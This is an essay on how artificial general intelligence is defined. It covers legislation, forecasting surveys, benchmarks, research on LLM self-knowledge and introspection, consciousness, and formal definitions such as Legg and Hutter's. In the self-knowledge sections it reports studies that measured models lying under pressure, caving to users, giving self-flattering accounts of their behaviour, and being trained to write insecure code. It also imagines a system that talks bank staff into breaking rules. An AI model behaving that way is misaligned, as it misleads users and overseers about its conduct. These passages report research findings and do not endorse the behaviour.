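Congress also used the term without defining it. Section 1535 of the *FY2026 NDAA* (2025), the annual defence authorisation act, which became law in December 2025, orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee on the future of AI. The committee must write a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", analyse which technologies could lead to it, and assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing it. The section defines terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI.

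An earlier version of the bill did have a definition, which Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, quotes as referring to systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". This is closer to Morris and colleagues' definition than to the charter's, because it concerns cognitive tasks and not paid work. The word "potential" makes it very loose, since an optimist could say that today's systems already have the potential to match people once engineers improve them.

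Leaving AGI undefined probably does little harm here, because the section only requires officials to study AGI, report to Congress by the end of January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. They can explain in the report what they took the term to mean. A law that banned AGI, taxed it or required a licence to build it would need a definition that a company could check its own systems against.

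### How the wording changes forecasts

Forecasters have to interpret definitions too, and small differences in wording can move their answers by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey from the autumn of 2023 in which the forecast was 2047 for AI that can do every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour.

The two questions are more alike than those dates suggest. Both asked what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and both excluded cases where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Of the 2,778 researchers surveyed, 1,714 answered the question about every task and 774 the one about full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the answers were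 about 70 years apart, and surveys in 2016 and 2022 had found gaps of more than 60 years.

Grace and her colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some people may also not have considered physical work until they read the word "occupations", or may have estimated when employers would automate the jobs instead of when they could.

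The wording of the question changed the estimates even when the definition stayed the same. Asking how many years it would take to reach a given probability of machines outperforming people at every task put the 50% point at 17 years, while asking for the probability after a given number of years put it at 34. The survey is now three years old, so its dates are mainly of historical interest, but newer surveys may also be sensitive to wording.

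The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 used a far more specific definition. Its median dates for AGI, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The median expert thought arrival before 2100 was 80 per cent likely, so the experts' median date implies roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The experts were also very uncertain about the date, giving a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, on the same assumption.

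The institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be years after a machine met the definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI by the 90th-percentile professional in its main text, but a footnote describes a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The gap between these two standards is large in many occupations. For example, a lawyer who is better than nine in ten colleagues may be a partner at a good local firm, while the best lawyer in the country argues before the Supreme Court.

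### Measuring machines on paid work

Forecasts about AGI can take decades to check, while benchmark results are available now. The institute's panel also made predictions about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks a machine can complete. Length means the time human experts need, not the time the machine takes. A model with a two-hour time horizon at 80 per cent success completes about four in five tasks that take experts two hours.

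When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median forecast for when the horizon would reach eight hours, a full working day, was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the general public.

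Unlike the charter, the time horizon has a clear reference group and a clear unit. It is also closer to paid work than an exam is, because people earn a living by writing software. But METR's own definition of AGI is much broader: a system that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last for months. Computer programmer is only one of the 22 jobs on Nilsson's list, and even that job includes finding out what a customer wants and persuading colleagues to change their plans, which a set of software tasks doesn't measure.

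## The requirement of self-awareness

Definitions of AGI based on work don't require self-understanding, which employers rarely care about when they want software written. In the passage that Burnell and colleagues quote, Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book requires both self-understanding and "autonomous self-control." Some popular accounts go further. In IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Bergmann and Downie (2024) say that strong AI usually refers to consciousness or a true mind. They also list consciousness among the proposed definitions of AGI, though they think it an impractical one. In their view, people confuse strong AI with AGI because they assume that general intelligence either requires consciousness or produces it.

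Having an accurate model of oneself, monitoring one's own thinking (metacognition) and being conscious don't always occur together. For example, many tired drivers feel sleepy but still believe they are driving well.

### Describing one's own habits

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether language models can describe their own habits. They fine-tuned the models, training them further on narrow sets of examples. One model learned to choose gambles over guaranteed payments, and another to write insecure code. A third learned a game in which a player steers a conversation so that the other person says a secret word. The examples showed the habits without describing them, yet the models could describe them. The gambling model called itself risk-seeking.

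Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments on other models, with questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. They classed all the answers about gambling as self-aware, along with 82 to 85 per cent of those about insecure code and 56 to 72 per cent of those about the word game. They got similar results by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to the network's internal activity, without changing the network itself. This suggests that a constant push towards risk could make a model both choose gambles and say the word "risk", without examining its own choices.

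It is also fairly easy for a model to describe in one word a habit that researchers have just trained into it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, set a harder test. They measured how twelve models behaved on nine sets of tasks, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning as separate models. The tasks covered behaviour such as lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model to predict how its behaviour would vary from one situation to another.

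The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behaviour slightly better, at 0.28. On some tasks most of the measurable variation was particular to each model, so similar behaviour across models doesn't explain the failure. Asking about the model itself did clearly make the answers more flattering, with models estimating their own rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general.

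Advanced models make simple mistakes about themselves too. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a school arithmetic problem, which both solved. Adding a short misleading statement changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of GPT-5.5's ten trials and all ten of Gemini's. Yet when asked whether the statement would change their answers, both models answered no. People also predict their own behaviour badly, as Zeng and colleagues point out, so a definition that compares machines with people can't require perfect self-knowledge.

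A machine needs some knowledge of its habits if it has to plan around them, but it can get that knowledge without introspection. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own past behaviour, a different model reading the same record made better predictions than they did. A developer could therefore give a machine an accurate description of itself, much as an employee learns from a manager's review that he interrupts people.

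### Knowing what one knows

Metacognition is more plausibly part of competence. A pharmacist with an excellent memory could still be bad at her job if she couldn't tell which drug interactions she knew and which she was guessing. She would have to look up every prescription or risk poisoning someone. A machine that works without supervision needs the same ability, because nobody else is there to notice when its answers are unreliable.

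Burnell and colleagues use "metacognition" broadly, to include knowledge of one's own abilities and habits, and monitoring, such as estimating whether an answer is right, noticing errors and judging where a piece of information came from. It also includes control, such as changing strategy after a mistake, which is close to what Goertzel and Pennachin call self-control. None of these abilities requires the system to have experiences. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in metacognition, or in any of their other nine faculties, to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

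A language model's stated confidence can be useless as a guide to its accuracy. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated its confidence at 100 on eleven of twelve factual questions and 95 on the other, whether or not it was right. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026) found that models' stated confidence had almost no relationship to their accuracy before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning substantially improved the relationship in all ten models tested.

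Even when a model's confidence predicts its performance, that confidence may not reflect self-knowledge. A student who predicts that he will fail a question on quantum field theory may know only that most people would. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared the models in pairs. When one model predicted that it could answer a question and the other predicted that it couldn't, the confident one had only a tiny advantage, which disappeared after adjusting for differences in overall ability. A model's confidence predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted the model's own.

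Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because some models tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as the self-knowledge they sought. An employer might not mind, since people also find out whether they can lift a suitcase by trying. Moran and Whiting also found that, on three of the six benchmarks, a simple program that used surface features of a model's reasoning predicted its success better than the model's own yes-or-no answer did. If a developer built such a program into the system, Burnell and colleagues would count it, like any other built-in tool.

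*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts methods that psychologists use with animals, instead of asking models about themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate whose record it has seen. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions, so he could check whether it passed along the ones it tended to get wrong. After he controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's length and subject, the correlation between passing a question along and getting it wrong was at most 0.3. In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and must give a different one. To succeed, it has to anticipate what it would normally say. Some recent models had modest success.

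The Delegate Game gives some evidence of self-monitoring that Moran and Whiting's questions didn't detect, perhaps because models use information in their decisions that they don't report. Newer models may also be better at self-monitoring. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which models such as GPT-5 could report on their decision processes about as well as people can, while the older GPT-4o could not. It also cites evidence that long chains of reasoning can improve a model's answers but make the model worse at judging them.

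### Detecting an injected thought

A model can judge a question's difficulty from the question alone, without detecting anything about its own internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether versions of Claude could detect a concept he had added to their activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads and writes. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about a given word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern representing the concept. He then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

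At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It had to report the injection before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Some of its failures were odd. After Lindsey injected "ocean", it once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

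In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a random word into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually said it was an accident. When he also injected the word's concept into Claude's activations before the reply, Claude more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for it. This suggests that the model partly relied on a trace of its earlier intentions.

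Other researchers soon questioned how much the injection experiments showed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. Both models often detected an injection without correctly identifying the concept. Of Qwen's wrong answers, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Qwen named the right concept far less often when the injection stopped before it began to answer. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but name the concept only because the injection makes them tend to talk about it. If so, naming the concept correctly is no extra evidence of introspection.

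Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are detecting interference with their activations specifically, rather than anything unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had seemed to detect injections also reported one in many of these trials. When asked to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's Claude in this way, and they don't claim to have shown that models lack introspection. They argue that detecting an injection isn't enough to establish introspection, because a simple rule that reported interference whenever the activations grew too large could also succeed.

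*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) makes a better case for introspection by looking inside the networks. In Google's Gemma 3, the researchers found early components that respond to many kinds of injection and suppress later components that otherwise make the model answer "no". They also found that naming the concept depends on largely different components, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's account. The mechanism is more complicated than a general tendency to say "yes", but it could still be just a detector of unusual activity. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) goes further and interprets its results as metacognition in a functional sense, because the model processes information about its internal state before answering.

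These studies show that some language models can detect some changes to their internal states, though unreliably and under artificial conditions. They don't show that the models can generally explain their own thinking. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether models can access their inner states in ways an outsider can't.

### Intelligence and experience

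In 1949, a year before Turing published his test, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine could not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt and knew that it had written it. He required both emotion and self-awareness. Lindsey's experiment with the inserted word bears on whether a machine can know what it meant to write, but not on whether it feels anything.

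Turing called Jefferson's objection the argument from consciousness. He replied that, taken to its extreme, it means that the only way to be sure a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. Instead of arguing about this endlessly, people follow what he called the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. When the examiner asks why it wrote "a summer's day" and not "a winter's day", the machine explains that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep giving answers like this. He agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question about machines.

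This is a good reply to someone who demands certainty, but a weaker one to someone who wants only good evidence, because people have other reasons to think that their neighbours are conscious. Their neighbours have brains like their own and learned to talk about feelings while apparently having them. A language model learned to talk about feelings from people's writing, so its remarks about winter are much weaker evidence that it feels anything.

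There are also reasons to think that intelligence and experience can occur separately. A newborn baby can presumably feel pain long before it can solve problems. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain have a condition called blindsight. They say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but when asked to guess, they can point to objects there with surprising accuracy. This shows that some skilled behaviour is possible without the experience that normally accompanies it, but it doesn't show that all intelligence is possible without experience. People with blindsight rarely use this ability unless prompted, which suggests that conscious sight may do something useful.

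Some philosophers think that real understanding needs experience. After his Chinese room argument, Searle maintained that a state can be mental only if it could in principle be conscious. Frank Jackson's 1982 story about a scientist called Mary gives the idea some appeal, although Jackson wrote it for a different purpose. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something. Similarly, a machine that had read everything about grief might not fully know what grief is.

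A defender of competence-based definitions can accept this. A person blind from birth may lack part of what others understand by "red" and still teach optics very well. If some task requires conscious experience, a machine without it will fail a test of that task, so the definition doesn't need to mention consciousness. The same reply applies to the claims of biological naturalists.

The experiments on self-knowledge don't settle whether language models are conscious, and Lindsey says he isn't trying to answer that question. A mechanism that detects an injected pattern might work with or without experience, and the detection rate would be the same either way. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers gave models an internal state representing pain. The state changed the models' behaviour, but they hardly ever reported it more often than in comparison trials. After training, a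 model could name the state without error. These results don't show whether the model felt pain, because it might have felt pain without reporting it before training, and researchers had taught it to make the later reports.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested the suspicion that training models to deny having thoughts was hiding some of what they could detect. Removing the part of Gemma's activity associated with refusing requests raised the share of injections it detected from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. A model's denials may therefore reflect how it was trained to respond as much as what it can detect.

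### When one word covers all three

If a definition of AGI includes the term "self-aware" without explaining it, people may dismiss a capable system because it seems to have no inner life. Suppose a bank's directors hear that a new system can write its own software, move money and talk employees into breaking the rules, but that it isn't conscious. If they think AGI has to be conscious, they may treat the system as ordinary software and skip the precautions, even though it could do the same damage whether or not it feels anything.

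People can also take ability as a sign of awareness. Ackerman cites surveys in which 20 to 30 per cent of users believed that language models were already sentient, and attributes much of this to how convincingly the models talk about themselves. A user who believes this may also trust a model's statements about its own behaviour, although Blandfort and Pawar found that these are unreliable and tend to be too favourable. Conversely, people who looked for consciousness only in the most capable systems would miss a machine that could suffer without being clever, as a mouse presumably can.

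A buyer who needs self-monitoring can ask for it specifically. A hospital, for example, could require that a diagnostic system flag most of the cases it gets wrong, but not so many others that doctors ignore the warnings. The hospital could check this against its own records, but it would have no way to check whether the system is self-aware.

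## Definitions of intelligence that leave humans out

Most definitions of machine intelligence use people as the standard, for example by requiring a machine to talk like a person or do a person's job. Some researchers have instead tried to define intelligence in a way that applies equally to a person, a dog and a computer program. The best-known attempt is by Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

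### From a sentence to a formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and condensed their common features into a single definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it interacts with. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins fall is the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. An intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the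 guess.

Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can't assume that every agent understands instructions. People train dogs the same way, with treats for the right behaviour.

For the "wide range of environments", they include every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe, even if chance plays a part in it. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, and measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The formula is:

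Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), adding up over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π (pi) | The agent, as a rule giving the probability of each action after any history |
| μ (mu) | One environment, as a rule giving the probability of each observation and reward |
| E | All computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ |
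| K(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of μ, in bits |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ |
| Υ(π) (upsilon) | The universal intelligence of agent π |

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one has a universal intelligence of 0.9 × 1/8, or about 0.113. An agent that scores 0.5 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one has a universal intelligence of only about 0.063, because the perfect score adds less than 0.001. Complex environments can matter somewhat more in the full sum, which can include many more environments of complexity 10 than of complexity 3, but any single complex environment counts for very little.

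Deep Blue would get a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation and repeats the best one nine times out of ten. They don't know how a person would score, but they suggest that a person might not do much better than some learning programs, because much of the human brain specialises in handling signals from human senses.

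Legg and Hutter's definition is based entirely on competence. In response to Block's example of a lookup machine, they write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent that succeeds across a huge range of environments uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table.

### Why simple environments count for more

The weighting comes from Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter point out that ordinary intelligence tests already reward its use. Anyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but an examiner would mark its fifth number, 58, wrong.

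An intelligent choice can still turn out badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man repeatedly points to a $10 note and asks "Yes or no?", and he hands over the note whenever the answer is yes. After a dozen rounds, any sensible person says yes, without knowing that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. Someone not intelligent enough to see the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter therefore want a measure that rewards good guesses on average. Their weighting does this because environments with simple patterns dominate the total. The unequal weights also let them avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns averages that count all problems equally.

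*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Some experimental evidence also counts against the razor. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) reports experiments in binary arithmetic in which choosing the least restrictive rule that fit the examples, rather than the simplest, improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent. Binary arithmetic is a narrow domain, but the result shows that simplicity isn't always the best guide.

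Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter don't think this disqualifies the definition, which they compare with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every pattern, but if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the concept, and a reason to be wary of defining AGI by a fixed list of benchmarks. The comparison isn't exact, though, because a single pattern shows that a sequence isn't random, whereas failure in a single environment is usually very weak evidence about an agent's universal intelligence.

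### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so to measure complexity Legg and Hutter have to choose an abstract computer, which they call the reference machine. The choice makes little difference to the complexity of a long string, because switching machines adds at most the length of a program that translates between them. But it can change an agent's score a lot, because each one-bit change in an environment's complexity halves or doubles that environment's weight.

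In the example with two environments, suppose that another reference machine has a long code for the first environment and a short one for the second, so that the first has a complexity of 10 and the second 3, instead of the reverse. The first agent's score falls from about 0.113 to 0.001, and the second's rises from about 0.063 to 0.125. The second agent now counts as the more intelligent one, although neither agent has changed.

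Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

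Leike and Hutter constructed a reference machine that makes it seem very likely that any departure from a fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. An AIXI that uses this machine follows the routine as long as it expects at least a little reward from doing so, so it never discovers that the punishment isn't real. If the routine correctly predicts only every third digit in a string of 0s and 1s, AIXI does worse than it would by tossing a coin. With a bad enough routine, AIXI's score on an ordinary reference machine can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

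Leike and Hutter also found that, for any agent a computer can run, there is a reference machine that puts the agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For example, an agent that does nothing scores as almost maximally intelligent on one of these machines.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, so their result doesn't refute the earlier expectation about simple machines. But it does mean the definition is incomplete until someone says which reference machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another, and found no stable answer. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't help much, because someone then has to choose the standard.

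### Goals as rewards

Universal intelligence also depends on treating every goal as a quantity of reward. A cat that doesn't care for the treats on offer will get a low score, however clever it is at getting what it does want. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might be intelligent without pursuing anything, but think that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Their reply doesn't cover the cat, which has goals that the examiner hasn't guessed.

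An agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which Legg and Hutter compare to a person taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system to judge the state of the environment, but they include that system in the environment for simplicity.

In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) objects that the framework fits poorly where there is no clear goal or reward, as with programs that generate pictures. The framework could still be applied if an examiner rewarded the program for good pictures, but the program's score would then depend on the examiner's taste.

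### Giving the test to people and programs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning the definition into a practical test isn't straightforward. The obvious method is to generate random programs that describe environments, put the agent in each one, and weight each score by the program's length. An examiner also needs a complexity measure that a computer can calculate. One option is Levin complexity, which depends on a program's running time as well as its length, so a short program that runs for a billion years no longer counts as simple.

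José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin complexity in the C-Test of 1998, which Legg and Hutter describe as the only formal definition of intelligence to have produced a usable test. Test takers find the missing letter in series such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m and the complexity is 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x is harder, with a complexity of 12. It alternates between one series that runs backwards through the alphabet and another that skips every second letter, so the next letter is g. Each question has one explanation much simpler than the rest, which makes the answers less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter say that people's results on the test were intuitively reasonable.

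Legg and Hutter think the C-Test's main weakness is that the person or machine taking it only observes patterns, while succeeding in the world also requires action. Specialised programs can also do well on tests of this kind. They cite work on a program that could get a respectable score on IQ tests, and note that it might be next to useless at anything else.

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive alternative, the anytime intelligence test. Its environments become more complex when the agent does well and simpler when it does badly, so the test can suit both slow learners and brilliant ones. The examiner can stop the test at any time and get an estimate, which is more reliable the longer the test has run.

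The following year, they and their colleagues gave a simplified version to people and to Q-learning, a standard program that learns from rewards by trial and error. The players moved between cells while two objects, one good and one bad, followed a hidden pattern and left rewards and penalties behind. The people and the program got similar scores.

This fits Legg and Hutter's guess that people might not score much higher than some learning programs. Few people would conclude from it that Q-learning is about as intelligent as a person, because people can also run a household, learn a language and design algorithms such as Q-learning. A more plausible explanation is that short, abstract games give people little chance to use what they have learned elsewhere. People may also spend much of the time working out what the game is about, since an examiner who communicates only through rewards can't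 easily separate learning the task from performing it.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a test that doesn't use people as the standard, but comparing people with programs is still the best available check on whether the test measures intelligence. A result that doesn't rank people above the program is suspect because people are obviously more intelligent.

### Adapting with too little of everything

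AIXI has unlimited time and memory, but Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, thinks the purpose of intelligence is to cope with limits on both. He defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* (2014) traces this definition to 1995.

*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains what Wang means by "insufficient". The system is finite, so it can't store or process everything. It works in real time, and it is open, meaning nobody specifies its tasks before building it. To adapt, it has to use past experience to predict the future and divide its limited resources among unlimited demands. An emergency nurse works under these conditions. Patients arrive with problems nobody listed in advance, and the nurse has to act before knowing everything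 that matters.

By this definition, a program that sorts names into alphabetical order isn't intelligent, however fast it is, because its programmer has given it a complete method and it never learns. A newborn baby may qualify even though it can do very little. *AI in arbitrary world* (2012) makes a similar distinction between intellect and education. It is easy to write a program that plays noughts and crosses, but much harder to write one that can work out the game when placed in a world where winning depends on doing so. A machine taking Turing's test, by contrast, needs its education before the test begins.

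Legg and Hutter consider Wang's clause about resources "either superfluous, or wrong". They say that if resources are always limited, a definition doesn't need to mention the limit. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. And a rat with a human's mental abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller.

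The rat example counts against a definition that measures ability per gram of brain, but Wang didn't propose that. The point about powerful computers is better, since people usually judge intelligence by results. But the clause isn't superfluous, because it affects what engineers try to build. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) adopts Wang's assumption and concludes that its designers can't expect optimal behaviour from their systems. An engineer who starts from AIXI, by contrast, tries to approximate an optimum that no machine can reach.

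A bigger problem for Wang's definition is measurement, as *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* points out. The definition describes what kind of thing intelligence is but gives no way to decide which of two adaptive systems has more of it. Chen (2026) writes in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that Wang cares about the effort to adapt rather than the outcome, which makes measurement even harder because examiners see the outcome, not the effort.

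### Wang's five kinds of definition

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang argued that most researchers agree that AI should resemble the human mind in some respect but disagree about which one. He sorted their definitions into five kinds, and most definitions of AGI fit his scheme.

| What the machine shares with the human mind | Example |
|---|---|
| Structure | A model of the brain, copied neuron by neuron |
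| Behaviour | Turing's imitation game |
| Capability | Nilsson's employment test |
| Function | Burnell and colleagues' ten mental faculties |
| Principle | Wang's adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources |

The kinds become more abstract from top to bottom. A machine that shares only a principle with people may have no brain-like parts, fail the Turing test and be unable to do office work. Wang's definition therefore leaves humans out only partly, because it keeps one principle that he thinks they share with every other intelligent system.

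Chen explains that Wang used four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap to choose between definitions. A good definition should be exact, simple, and close to the word's ordinary meaning, and it should help scientists discover general laws. Carnap thought such definitions could be more or less satisfactory but not strictly right or wrong. Zoologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept was more useful to them, although it departed from what people had meant by "fish".

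These criteria can conflict. Legg and Hutter's formula is far more exact than Wang's sentence, although it leaves the choice of reference machine open, but Wang's sentence is easier to apply to a nurse. Chen uses the same criteria and prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions.

Chen reports that 56 per cent of respondents in one survey endorsed Wang's definition. In one of the replies to Wang that a journal published in 2020, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended John McCarthy's older definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. McCarthy's definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, and it differs from Wang's mainly in how it treats success. On Wang's account, a person who adapts sensibly to a hopeless situation shows intelligence even if they fail.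 McCarthy's definition is easier to test because an examiner can measure whether goals are achieved.

### The artificial scientist

Bennett starts from Wang's idea of adaptation but objects to treating intelligence as a property of software. What a program achieves depends on the hardware that runs it and the surroundings in which someone judges the results. The same control program might steer one robot across a room and another into a wall, so Bennett sees no point in saying how intelligent the program is by itself. He calls this mistake computational dualism, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. He thinks it underlies both Legg and Hutter's definition and François Chollet's, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills.

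Bennett proposes assessing the whole system. He considers one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some others as well. He says this accounts for how much data and energy each system needs. His comparison avoids Legg and Hutter's weights, but it leaves most pairs of systems unranked. For example, it can't rank a robot that can weld a car but can't remove an appendix against a surgeon who can remove an appendix but can't weld.

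Bennett's standard for AGI is an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. This is demanding and fairly concrete, and it gives more weight to discovery than most job-based definitions do. But Bennett had criticised definitions based on human-level performance as anthropocentric and hard to quantify, and his own has the same problems. He doesn't specify which scientist, and a good field biologist and a good string theorist adapt to very different things.

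### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar abandons the search for a single scale. He argues that nobody can meaningfully call a machine AGI without specifying a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget for resources such as computing power and time. A machine must meet nine requirements relative to these choices, including breadth, transfer of learning from one task to another, robustness, and confidence that matches its accuracy. Majumdar's main point is sound, but several of his theorems about this definition prove less than he says.

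According to the first theorem, a machine can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. Majumdar proves this with two mixes of one task each, where the machine does the first task well and the second badly. The proof doesn't show that the machine meets the other requirements on the first mix, such as transfer, and a mix of one task is a strange test of generality. Still, the conclusion is hard to deny, since a machine that can do all the work in an office may be unable to do any of the work on a farm.

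Majumdar also says that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a machine lose its status as AGI. But the proof requires the change to be larger than the failure rate that the definition allows, so it can't be arbitrarily small once that rate is fixed. Suppose a definition lets a machine fail 5 per cent of tasks, and one machine fails 1 per cent. An examiner would have to replace about 4 per cent of the tasks with ones that the machine fails before the machine lost its status. An arbitrarily small change would be enough only if the machine were already at the limit.

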